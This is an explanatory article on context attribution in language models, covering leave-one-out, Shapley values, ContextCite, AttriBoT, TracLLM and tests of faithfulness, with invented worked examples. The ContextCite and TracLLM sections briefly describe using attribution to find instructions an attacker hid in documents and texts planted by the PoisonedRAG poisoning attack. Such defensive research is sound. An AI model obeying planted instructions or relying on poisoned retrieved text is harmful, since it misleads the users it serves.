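# How a model's output depends on its input context, and how attribution methods trace that dependence

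## What does it mean for an output to depend on its context?

Attribution, in the study of neural networks, is the attempt to identify which parts of a model's input or internal machinery led to a particular output. For an image classifier, the parts of the input are usually pixels or regions. For a language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, they are pieces of text, such as a retrieved web page, a paragraph of a contract or a single word. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named the language-model version "context attribution" and used it to check generated statements, cut unhelpful material out of long prompts and find text that an attacker had planted in a document. Other researchers study which internal parts of the model carried the influence from the input to the output.

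### The next token, given everything before it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it.

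Take this prompt, about a museum that does not exist, so that no model can have learned its history in training:

> The Tarrow Museum opened in 1962. Its café opened in 1985. The museum itself opened in the year

Suppose a model gives "1962" a probability of 0.80, "1985" a probability of 0.15, and everything else the remaining 0.05. (All the figures for this prompt are invented, and they treat a year as one token, though many models split it into several.)

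The model first computes a logit for each token, a raw score $z_t$ that can be any number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A gap of about 1.7 between the logits of "1962" and "1985" gives the ratio of 0.80 to 0.15. Because the probabilities must add up to one, a piece of text can make "1962" less likely by raising the logit of "1985", even if the logit of "1962" stays the same.

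The context is everything the model receives before it produces the output, including instructions, documents, examples and earlier turns of a conversation. A source is a unit of the context that gets an attribution score. It can be as small as a token or as large as a document, but the sentence is the natural choice here. An ablation removes, masks or replaces a source or part of the model to see how the output changes. An attribution score is a number that represents how much a source or part of the model contributed to a chosen output.

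The plainest such score is the leave-one-out effect. Let $C$ be the full context, $s_i$ one source in it, and $R$ the response that the model gave with the full context in place. Then

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use this formula in *AttriBoT*, but write the user's question separately because they do not score it. $R$ stays fixed, so after each deletion the model only computes the probability of the original answer and does not generate a new one. Scoring $n$ sources this way takes $n+1$ runs of the model.

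Suppose that deleting the first sentence of the museum prompt lowers the probability of "1962" from 0.80 to 0.001. With natural logarithms, the leave-one-out effect of that sentence is about 6.7. Suppose that deleting the café sentence instead raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.95. Its effect is about −0.17, which is negative because the sentence made "1962" less likely. "1962" is the most probable token with or without the café sentence, so the score reflects a change in probability that a reader could not see from the printed answers alone.

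The scores also apply only to the chosen output. If the model had written "1985", the café sentence would have a large positive score and the museum sentence a negative one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice of output explicit by starting from a "measurement function", which is any fixed rule that turns a run of the model into one number, such as the log-probability of a given response. The paper also contrasts leave-one-out with Shapley values, which average a source's contribution over many subsets of the context. If another sentence repeated the date 1962, deleting either copy would change little, so both leave-one-out effects would be small, while Shapley values would split the credit between the two sentences. Both results are valid because the two methods measure different things.

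### What happens between the context and the output

Almost all of the models in question are transformers. The description that most research on their internals uses goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$,

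$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The stream is a shared channel that does no computing of its own. Every part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so an early part can directly affect a much later one. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into logits. Because that vector is a sum, the logit of "1962" is also a sum, with one direct contribution from each part that added to the stream.

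$\text{Attn}$ stands for a set of attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that which positions a head draws on is separate from what it moves from them. $\text{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) stands for a block of artificial neurons that transforms the vector at each position without using any other position. In the museum prompt, the answer has to appear at the final token, "year", but the date is many tokens earlier. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any influence of the first sentence on the answer must pass through at least one of them.

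MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts learned in training, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They are one place where in-weight knowledge, which the model can produce without finding it in the context, can enter an answer.

Attention heads, MLP layers and single neurons are all components. Neurons are hard to use in explanations because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the space of possible stream vectors that each represent one recognisable property, such as "this is a year". The strength of a feature $\phi$ in a vector $h$ is roughly the projection $\phi^\top h$. Models appear to store more features than the space has dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The idea that features are directions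 is best treated as Barez and colleagues treat it, as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

A trained model uses the same fixed set of weights for every prompt, whether the prompt is about museums or tax law. Even mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, choose those blocks from the same set for every prompt.

### Influence, knowledge and support

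People who ask whether an answer "came from" a document may mean any of three things.

The leave-one-out effect directly addresses whether text in the context changed the output. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this kind of attribution contributive in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

Or they may ask whether the document supports the answer, which Worledge and colleagues call corroborative attribution. Whether "The Tarrow Museum opened in 1962" supports the answer "1962" depends only on those two texts, so it doesn't matter which model or person wrote the answer.

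The harder question is whether the model used the knowledge that the document contains. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) separate this question from the effect of the text. If we replace the invented museum with the Louvre, which opened in 1793 and appears many times in any large model's training data, deleting the sentence that gives the date may change almost nothing, because the model can produce "1793" without it. The sentence still supports the answer, but the deletion can't show whether the model took the date from the sentence or from its weights.

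A more direct test is to edit the context. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. They took the false value in an answer as evidence that the model had relied on the passage, and the original value as evidence that it had relied on memory. By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory across six models. They concede that a model might use a passage and still give the original value after the passage is edited. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) make the general point that output can be consistent with the context without being governed by it.

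The answers come apart in ordinary cases:

| Source and answer | Does deleting it change the output? | Did the model take the answer from it? | Does it support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarrow Museum sentence, answer "1962" | Yes, a great deal | Yes | Yes |
| Louvre sentence, answer "1793" | Hardly | Unclear | Yes |
| Café sentence, answer "1962" | Yes, a little | No | No |
| Café sentence, misread, answer "1985" | Yes, a great deal | Yes, wrongly | No |

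Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a case like the last row to argue for contributive attribution. A search for supporting text finds nothing, while a search for influential text finds the sentence that the model misread, which a person needs in order to correct the error.

### Irrelevant influence and spurious attribution

In the third row, the café sentence changes the probability of the answer even though it has no bearing on when the museum opened. We call the effect that task-irrelevant context has on the output irrelevant influence. A good attribution method should report this influence, even if it is unwelcome, because it is a real part of the model's behavior.

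Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, considers a model that continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The verb should be "is", because the subject is "key". If "cabinets" pushed the model towards the plural, a high attribution score on "cabinets" is correct, and it helps anyone debugging the model see that the wrong noun is influencing the verb.

Spurious attribution is credit given to a source or component that did not drive the output. Suppose someone pastes an email into an assistant and asks when the meeting is. The assistant replies "Tuesday at three", and a highlighting tool marks the legal disclaimer at the foot of the email as the reason. Deleting or rewriting the disclaimer doesn't change the probability of the reply, and nothing else in the email repeats its content, so the tool's attribution is wrong even though the model behaved normally.

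The two cases look alike, since each shows a high score on a piece of text that seems irrelevant. Common sense about relevance isn't enough to tell them apart, so we have to change the model's input or internals and see what happens. Faithfulness is the degree to which scores match the results of such changes.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a study of models' own statements about which inputs they relied on, uses definitions with the same structure. For each piece of information, it compares whether the information influenced the answer with whether the model credits it. If the information influenced the answer but the model doesn't credit it, the error is an omission. Crediting information that had no influence is a false attribution. Neither definition depends on relevance to the task, so a method that drops the café sentence from its list because the sentence looks silly there also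 makes an omission.

Some people would leave the café sentence off the list. Worledge and colleagues consider it a drawback that methods for tracing outputs to training data can flag examples whose content is unrelated to the output. This is a fair complaint when someone is looking for the origin of a piece of misinformation, because they need sources that both influenced the output and state the false claim. The remedy is to measure influence first and then check which sources support the output. Filtering the influence scores themselves would hide the cases in which a model's output depends on things it shouldn't.

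### One prompt or all prompts

A leave-one-out effect is a local account of one prompt and one response. We can't infer from the café sentence's −0.17 how mentioning cafés affects responses in general. A global account describes what a component does across all prompts.

Research on circuits, subsets of components and connections that together produce some behaviour, divides along similar lines. Barez and colleagues distinguish "query-level" work, which follows features through the model for a single input, from "capability" work, which looks for a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour over a dataset of prompts. Capability work is global only with respect to its dataset, and an average over prompts can hide a component that matters greatly for a few of them.

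The weights are the most global description, because they do not change from prompt to prompt. Since the residual stream is additive, multiplying the matrices between any two parts of the model gives a virtual weight, the direct effect of one token or feature on another. But this effect is only potential, and it may matter little or not at all on a given prompt.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that a token's largest weight can be a misleading guide to its effect on the output. The paper studies a one-layer model that can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting the final "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from "IN" to the next-token logits, the largest virtual weight is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight's measured effect on the model's predictions is about a thousandth of that of the most effective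 weights from "IN", because other paths through the model outweigh it. The model therefore has almost no tendency to write "utions" after "IN".

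## How can one tell whether an attribution is right?

People use attribution methods because they do not know how a trained model reached its output, so they cannot compare the scores with the model's true reasoning. Zhou and Shah discuss this problem in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). Instead, people can change the input and check whether the output changes as the scores imply.

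An attribution that picks out the words a sensible reader would pick is plausible, but it may not be faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each answer. It then compared several ways of scoring tokens, including attention weights and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered copies of the input. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, attention matched the human markings better than LIME (0.244 against 0.208, where 1 is a perfect match). But deleting the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.213 on average, against 0.036 for attention. Five of the seven datasets show this pattern. For the other two, LIME did better on both measures.

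### Deleting the highest-scoring text

We can illustrate the main tests by adding a third sentence to the museum prompt, just before the unfinished one: "A plaque by the door reads: Opened 1962." The table gives invented probabilities for the answer "1962" with different sentences left in. The unfinished sentence always stays. The table also compares two invented attribution methods. Method A scores the museum sentence 3, the plaque 2 and the café −1. Method B scores the museum sentence 1, the plaque 2 and the café 4. The last two columns show each method's total score for the sentences left in.

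| Sentences left in | Probability of "1962" | Sum, method A | Sum, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum, plaque | 0.97 | 5 | 3 |
| Museum | 0.95 | 3 | 1 |
| Museum, café, plaque | 0.90 | 4 | 7 |
| Museum, café | 0.80 | 2 | 5 |
| Café, plaque | 0.70 | 1 | 6 |
| Café | 0.001 | −1 | 4 |

The top-k log-probability drop, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, is the fall in the log-probability of the original response after deleting the $k$ sources with the highest scores:

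$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop} = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \text{top } k)$$

For method A with $k=1$, we delete the museum sentence, and the drop is only $\log 0.90 - \log 0.70 \approx 0.25$ because the plaque still gives the date. With $k=2$, we also delete the plaque sentence, and the drop is $\log 0.90 - \log 0.001 \approx 6.8$. Method B's drops are about −0.07 and −0.05, which are negative because deleting the café sentence makes "1962" more likely. Testing a single value of $k$ can therefore miss a good method's success, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues report results for one, three and five deleted sources.

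DeYoung and colleagues use two related measures, in plain probabilities. Let $x$ be the full input, $r$ the part that a method selects as its explanation, and $y$ the model's original answer. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model's confidence should fall when the text that mattered is removed. Sufficiency should be low, because that text alone should support the answer. Some papers flip the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. If each method selects its top two sentences, method A gets a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.001 = 0.899 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07. Method B gets −0.05 and 0.20, which is worse on both.

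When a method scores every token instead of selecting a fixed passage, the evaluator has to choose how many tokens to delete. DeYoung and colleagues avoid relying on one cutoff by deleting the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaging the results.

### Predicting other deletions

These measures depend only on which sources come out on top. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, uses all the scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took it from research on tracing outputs to training data. They delete random sets of sources and record the probability of the original response each time. An ablation vector $v$ has a 1 for each source left in and a 0 for each source removed. If $\tau_i$ is the score of source $i$, the predicted effect is the sum of the scores left in, and the LDS is the rank correlation between the actual probabilities $f$ and the predictions $\hat f$:

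$$\hat f(v) = \sum_i \tau_i v_i, \qquad \text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{f(v_1),\dots,f(v_m)\},\ \{\hat f(v_1),\dots,\hat f(v_m)\}\big)$$

Without ties, the correlation is $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (m(m^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between a row's two ranks. The six rows of the table serve as the sample, so $m = 6$. Method A ranks them correctly except that it swaps the second and third, so $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and the LDS is about 0.94. Method B has $\sum d_i^2 = 50$ and an LDS of about −0.43.

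Multiplying every score by ten leaves the LDS unchanged, so a high LDS doesn't mean that the predicted sizes are right. Another measure, infidelity, is the average squared error between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that what infidelity measures depends on how one changes the input, since adding random noise tests something different from removing features.

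### Text unlike any the model was trained on

All these tests run the model on altered input. Deleting scattered words from a film review, for example, leaves text that nobody would write. If the model's confidence then falls, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may handle broken text badly.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far this can distort a score. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a whole document, only the highlighted words, or the document without those words. They then used the detector in a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. The wrapper passed whole documents to the classifier as usual, but when the highlighted words were missing, it set the confidence in the original label to zero. The predictions on whole reviews and the explanations stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness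 of attention-based explanations for film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.38 without it.

The experiment shows that a comprehensiveness score depends partly on how the model handles text with deletions, which may have little to do with how it handles the text people give it. It doesn't show that published scores are inflated, because ordinary models don't contain such a detector. Retraining the model on text with deletions would make such inputs familiar, but Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining.

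*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a chat model may refuse to answer an unnatural input, and that replacement text written by a language model may contain patterns that the tested model picks up on. Knowledge stored in the model's weights can also hide the effect of a deletion, as in the Louvre example. Deleting whole sentences reduces the risk of a refusal because the remaining text can still read normally, as the museum prompt does without its café sentence.

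### Tests that favour methods of the same kind

Leave-one-out scores each part of the input by the effect of deleting it alone, so no other method can beat it on a test that uses only single deletions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore call it an "oracle" for the top-k drop at $k=1$. Zhou and Shah prove that it also can't be beaten on two other tests. The first checks whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted class. The second correlates the scores with the effects of deleting each word alone, and leave-one-out gets 1.0 because the two lists are identical.

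The advantage weakens when the test deletes several words together. Zhou and Shah compared methods on a sentiment classifier. They averaged comprehensiveness over all possible numbers of deleted words. Leave-one-out scored 0.509, integrated gradients, which deletes nothing, scored 0.525, and LIME scored 0.682. Deleting one word at a time misses evidence that the text repeats, like the date on the plaque.

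Zhou and Shah asked why anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality would not optimise them directly. They searched for the word ranking with the best combined result, and reached 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, both better than any standard method. They thought the search might find rankings that exploit quirks of the model, but found no strong evidence of this, and they recommend using the search itself as an explanation method.

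That is a reasonable position if the aim is to know what deletion does, but it limits what a ranking of methods can show. When a removal method beats attention weights on a removal test, the result shows that attention is a poor substitute for removal, but not that removal was the right thing to measure. The LDS has the same limit. ContextCite, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, fits its scores to random deletions, and the LDS then tests those scores on random deletions.

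### Scores that rise because more text stays in

Some researchers avoid hard deletion by masking tokens at random. In a pair of tests that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, each token's attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is its probability of staying in. The software replaces the vectors of the other tokens with zeros and measures how far the model's next-token distribution moves. If $\Delta_0$ is the distance after blanking the whole input and $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ the distance after this random masking, then

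$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}$$

This is a soft version of sufficiency, and higher values are better. The soft version of comprehensiveness, Soft-NC, uses one minus each score as the probability of being kept, so high-scoring tokens tend to be removed. Soft-NC is the resulting distance divided by $\Delta_0$.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in Soft-NS. A method that gives every token a score of 0.9 keeps about nine tenths of the text, so the output barely changes and Soft-NS is high, even though the method hasn't identified which tokens matter. On IMDb film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of blanking each token's internal representation, kept 8. Random scores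 ranked second of eight methods on Soft-NS, ahead of six established ones. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, ranked first and kept 62 words.

Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. It raises each of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the new scores average $\pi$. For example, if three tokens have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5, and $\pi$ is 0.3, a power of about 2.75 turns the scores into roughly 0.75, 0.15 and 0.002, which average 0.3 and keep their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

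On the IMDb reviews, the correction moved random scores from second place to last on the sufficiency test. Value Zeroing rose from last to the top two, and Grad-ELLM lost first place. Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM came first on the corrected comprehensiveness test for both models tested, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

Equal retention doesn't solve every problem, however. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, random scores ranked first on the corrected comprehensiveness test for one model and second for the other. If random scores can beat nearly every real method on a test, its results are weak evidence for any of those methods, at least on text that short. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that inputs with zeroed vectors may still differ from natural text.

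### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, divide faithfulness into two conditions. Both are relative to a stated set of interventions, meaning the particular changes that someone might make to the input or to the model's internals. The first is agreement: the scores must predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance $\xi$. If $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the output's logit and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ the change that the scores predict, then

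$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi$$

The second requirement is validity. The model's training must have included the altered states that the interventions produce or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Gradient attributions often disagree with the measured effect of removing part of the input. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the input, but people usually want to know what happens when a whole word or sentence is removed. Suppose a logit depends on the strength $a$ of some piece of evidence as $5 \cdot \min(a, 1)$, and $a$ is currently 3. A small change in $a$ has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but removing the evidence by setting $a$ to 0 lowers the logit by 5. A gradient predicts the effect of removal well only if the output changes roughly linearly as the evidence is removed, and ordinary training does nothing to ensure that.

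Perturbation methods measure the effect of removing text directly, so they don't have to infer the effect of a large change from that of a tiny one. When they fail, it is usually on validity, because the zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks they substitute for the text are often inputs that did not occur in the model's training.

They can also fail on agreement if someone uses their scores to predict the effect of a different intervention. In the three-sentence prompt, the leave-one-out effects of the museum sentence and the plaque are about 0.25 and 0.12. Their sum predicts that deleting both will lower the log-probability by 0.37, but the actual drop is 6.8. Because the scores are exactly right for single deletions and badly wrong for that pair, calling an attribution faithful makes little sense without naming the interventions.

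Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which built a model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy these conditions. It learned to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a familiar way to mark a position as unknown. The definition suits their product, but it is also useful apart from the product because it separates two faults that a single faithfulness score combines. It is less clear how strictly to apply validity to an ordinary language model. Such a model's training text includes many passages like the museum prompt with one sentence removed, and it seems reasonable to count them, even though no one trains the model to treat a missing sentence as a special state.

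### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a task in which they know what each possible cue would lead the model to do. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which a document assigns values to things, may later assign a new value, and ends with a query. The right answer is always the latest value. In every training document, the outdated value appears several times and the current one only once. A model can therefore answer every query correctly by taking either the latest value or the rarest, so researchers can't tell from its accuracy which rule it follows.

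Liao and Liang used one edit to distinguish between rules a model might follow when choosing an answer. Suppose a document gives the colour of a box as red, red, red and then blue. They change the second and third "red" to "blue". The latest value is still blue and the document is no longer than before, but the rarest value changes from blue to red. If the odds of "red" against "blue" go up, the model is responding to rarity. If they go down, repeating a value makes the model favour it. As a control, they changed the same number of tokens in statements about something else, and the result moved by no more than 0.015. This method attributes the answer to a rule and doesn't score individual tokens.

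They trained models in 25 settings with three random seeds each. All 75 runs reached at least 0.999 accuracy, yet the edit often gave different results for runs that differed only in their seed. In one setting, the odds of the outdated value rose in 9.8% of test documents for one run, 47.7% for another and 97.7% for the third. The sampling error was about 2.5 percentage points, so the first or third run alone would have looked conclusive. Since the training data favours neither rule, the result can't be attributed to the data, only to the individual run.

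The result also depended on when the test was run. Before the models learned to look up the item in the query, many copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before the model learned to look things up pointed strongly in the opposite direction from rarity, with the odds rising in fewer than 20% of documents. The paper's abstract describes these reversals as happening "at unchanged accuracy", but its detailed results don't support that. Accuracy ranged from 0.077 to 0.326 in the four settings examined where models settled on the copying shortcut. The 32 runs do show that the edit can strongly favor one of two rules when the model isn't yet using either.

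Reversals did happen at constant accuracy, but the evidence comes from individual runs. In one, the model could look up the right item by step 5,000 of training and answered every query correctly at each later check. The share of documents in which the odds rose was 0.23 at step 6,000 and 0.34 at step 10,000, then jumped to 0.86 at step 12,000. The change was not visible in either the accuracy or the training loss.

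## How do methods that remove parts of the context work?

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the deadline of a grant, and a search tool supplies two documents that both give it as 3 March. With neither document in the context, the model gives "3 March" a probability of 0.05. With either one alone the probability is 0.90, and with both it is 0.92. (These figures are invented.)

In plain probabilities, the leave-one-out effect of each document is 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02. Deleting both documents lowers the probability by 0.87, but the individual scores don't measure this joint effect, as with the two sentences that dated the museum.

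Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. Applied to context, the method adds the sources one at a time, and a source's value is the average amount it adds to the probability over every possible order. With two documents, there are two orders. If the first document is added before the second, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, a gain of 0.85. If it is added after the second, the gain is 0.02. The average is 0.435, and the second document gets the same value.

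For $n$ sources, let $v(S)$ be the probability of the response when only the sources in the set $S$ are in the context. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all sources. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before source $i$. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which is 0.87 here.

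The leave-one-out effect suits someone who is trimming a prompt and wants to know whether they can remove one document. Here the effect is only 0.02 for each document, so they can remove either one (though not both). The Shapley value is one rule for dividing the total effect among the sources, and the least core is another. The Shapley value doesn't predict the result of any deletion, since no deletion in this example changes the probability by 0.435.

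Sources can also depend on each other. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking a model whether Alice is taller than Charlie. One text states that Alice is taller than Bob, and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.90 with both texts and 0.05 with only one or neither. Leave-one-out gives each text a score of 0.85, so the scores add up to twice the total gain, while the Shapley value gives each 0.425. Running the model on each text alone would suggest that neither matters.

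The Shapley value takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the probability for all $2^n$ subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 sentences. The usual shortcut averages over a sample of random orders, but each order takes about $n$ runs of the model. Wang and colleagues found that this estimate is inaccurate with few orders, and that using many takes a great deal of computation.

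### Fitting a line to random deletions

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to estimate every sentence's score from a few dozen random deletions. It splits the context into sentences and keeps each one with probability 1/2. It then runs the model on the remaining sentences and records the probability $p$ of the original response. After repeating this with $m$ random masks, it converts each probability to log-odds, $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so they are easier to fit with a linear function.

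The next step is to find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(g_j - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $v_{ji}$ is 1 if mask $j$ keeps sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise. The first part is the error of the linear prediction. The second is a penalty, with $\lambda = 0.01$, that pushes the weights of unhelpful sentences to exactly zero. This kind of regression is known as LASSO. The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of sentence $i$.

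Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks. In one of their examples, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression would need at least as many masks as sentences, but if only $k$ of $d$ sentences matter, about $k \log d$ random masks are enough in theory. They counted how many sentences matter by deleting each one alone and checking whether the probability of the response changed by a factor of two or more. The count was usually small, but this test would miss both grant documents, so it may understate how many sentences a response draws on when the context repeats itself.

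ContextCite was tested on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries, with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Even with 32 masks, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on the top-k drop and the LDS. Leave-one-out needs one run per sentence, so ContextCite saves more runs when the context is longer. The Wikipedia articles in one dataset average 166 sentences, so 32 runs replace about 166. The news articles average 32 sentences, so the two methods need about the same number of runs.

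In tests where an attacker had hidden an instruction in a document, ContextCite also gave the hidden text the highest score more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets contained only 20 and 22 prompts. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a man who set himself on fire in protest, rather than to the hidden text. But the model refused even without the hidden text, so the attribution may well have been right.

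A linear fit assumes that each sentence adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever else is present. Fitting the four possible masks of the grant example, without the penalty, gives each document a weight of 2.69. This shows that both documents matter, but the predictions are poor:

| Documents kept | Actual probability | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Either one | 0.90 | 0.73 |
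| Both | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The fitted line predicts a drop of 0.25 from deleting one document, but the actual drop is 0.02. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect such failures when many sources contain the same information. They suggest holding out a few masks and checking how well the scores predict the model's output under them before trusting the result. Scoring single words instead of sentences also gave a lower LDS, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

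For two sources, the fitted weight is the Shapley value on the log-odds scale. With more sources the two differ, because nearly all of ContextCite's masks keep about half the sentences, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of subset. Kernel SHAP fits a similar regression but reweights the masks to recover Shapley values. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with Kernel SHAP by top-k drop, the sentences ContextCite ranked highest were more influential, especially with few masks. The comparison doesn't show which method divides credit better.

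### Making each deletion cheaper

Liu and colleagues keep leave-one-out as the target and try to compute it faster. AttriBoT, their system, combines three savings.

AttriBoT's first speedup is exact. A transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so deleting the fiftieth sentence doesn't change the model's internal results for the first forty-nine. AttriBoT stores those results (the "keys" and "values" that attention heads use) and recomputes only what comes after the deletion, which halves the computation on average.

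The second is a search from large units to small ones. For a context of 100 sentences in 10 equal paragraphs, plain leave-one-out needs 100 runs on 99 sentences each, or 9,900 sentences of processing. AttriBoT can instead delete each paragraph in turn (10 runs on 90 sentences), keep the two with the largest effects, and then delete each of their 20 sentences from a context that contains only those two paragraphs (20 runs on 19 sentences). The total is 1,280 sentences, about an eighth as many. This works if the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents.

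The third way to reduce computation is to use a smaller model from the same family. The large model writes the response, and the small one computes how deletions change the probability of that response. The small model doesn't need to be capable of writing the answer itself. In one test on HotpotQA, small models discarded half of the sources while keeping 90% of the important ones. The large model could then score the remaining sources properly.

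Together, these steps sometimes made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster for models of about 70 billion parameters, and the resulting scores were closer to the exact ones than those from other methods. Computing the scores could take a thirtieth of the time needed to generate the response.

The large model's own leave-one-out scores were the standard of comparison throughout, so an accurate approximation gives each grant document about 0.02, as the slow version does. Pruning can also change a source's score when another source repeats it. If an early step discards one of the two grant documents, the other's score rises to 0.85 because the shortened context no longer contains a second copy.

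### Searching for the texts behind an output

Wang and colleagues designed TracLLM to find the few texts in a long context that led to an output, for uses such as investigating an attack. The user chooses how many texts, $K$, to look for. TracLLM keeps splitting the context in half until it has more than $K$ groups, scores each group with an existing method such as the Shapley value, and keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups. It then splits each of those in half and repeats the scoring and selection until each group is a single text. For 200 texts and $K = 5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25, and each later round scores at most ten groups.

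TracLLM also changes how texts are scored. The average in the Shapley value includes many orders in which a text adds little because of what is already there, so TracLLM averages only the largest gains, for example the top 20%. In the grant example, half of each document's gains are 0.85 and half are 0.02, so each document now scores 0.85. These scores add up to far more than 0.87, so they no longer divide the total effect, but they do flag both documents, which an investigator would want if one of them were an attacker's. TracLLM can also run several attribution methods and give each text its highest score from any of them.

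Both changes can give credit to harmless texts, because the average of the top fifth of a text's measured gains is positive even if those gains vary at random around zero. Still, the method found 89% of the malicious texts that an attack called PoisonedRAG had planted among documents from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

*TokenShapley* (2025) scores single tokens with less computation. It computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts an output token by a weighted vote among the most similar entries in a store built from the context. Adding one entry either changes the result of the vote or doesn't, so a formula gives the Shapley values for all $N$ entries in about $N^2$ steps, without searching every subset.

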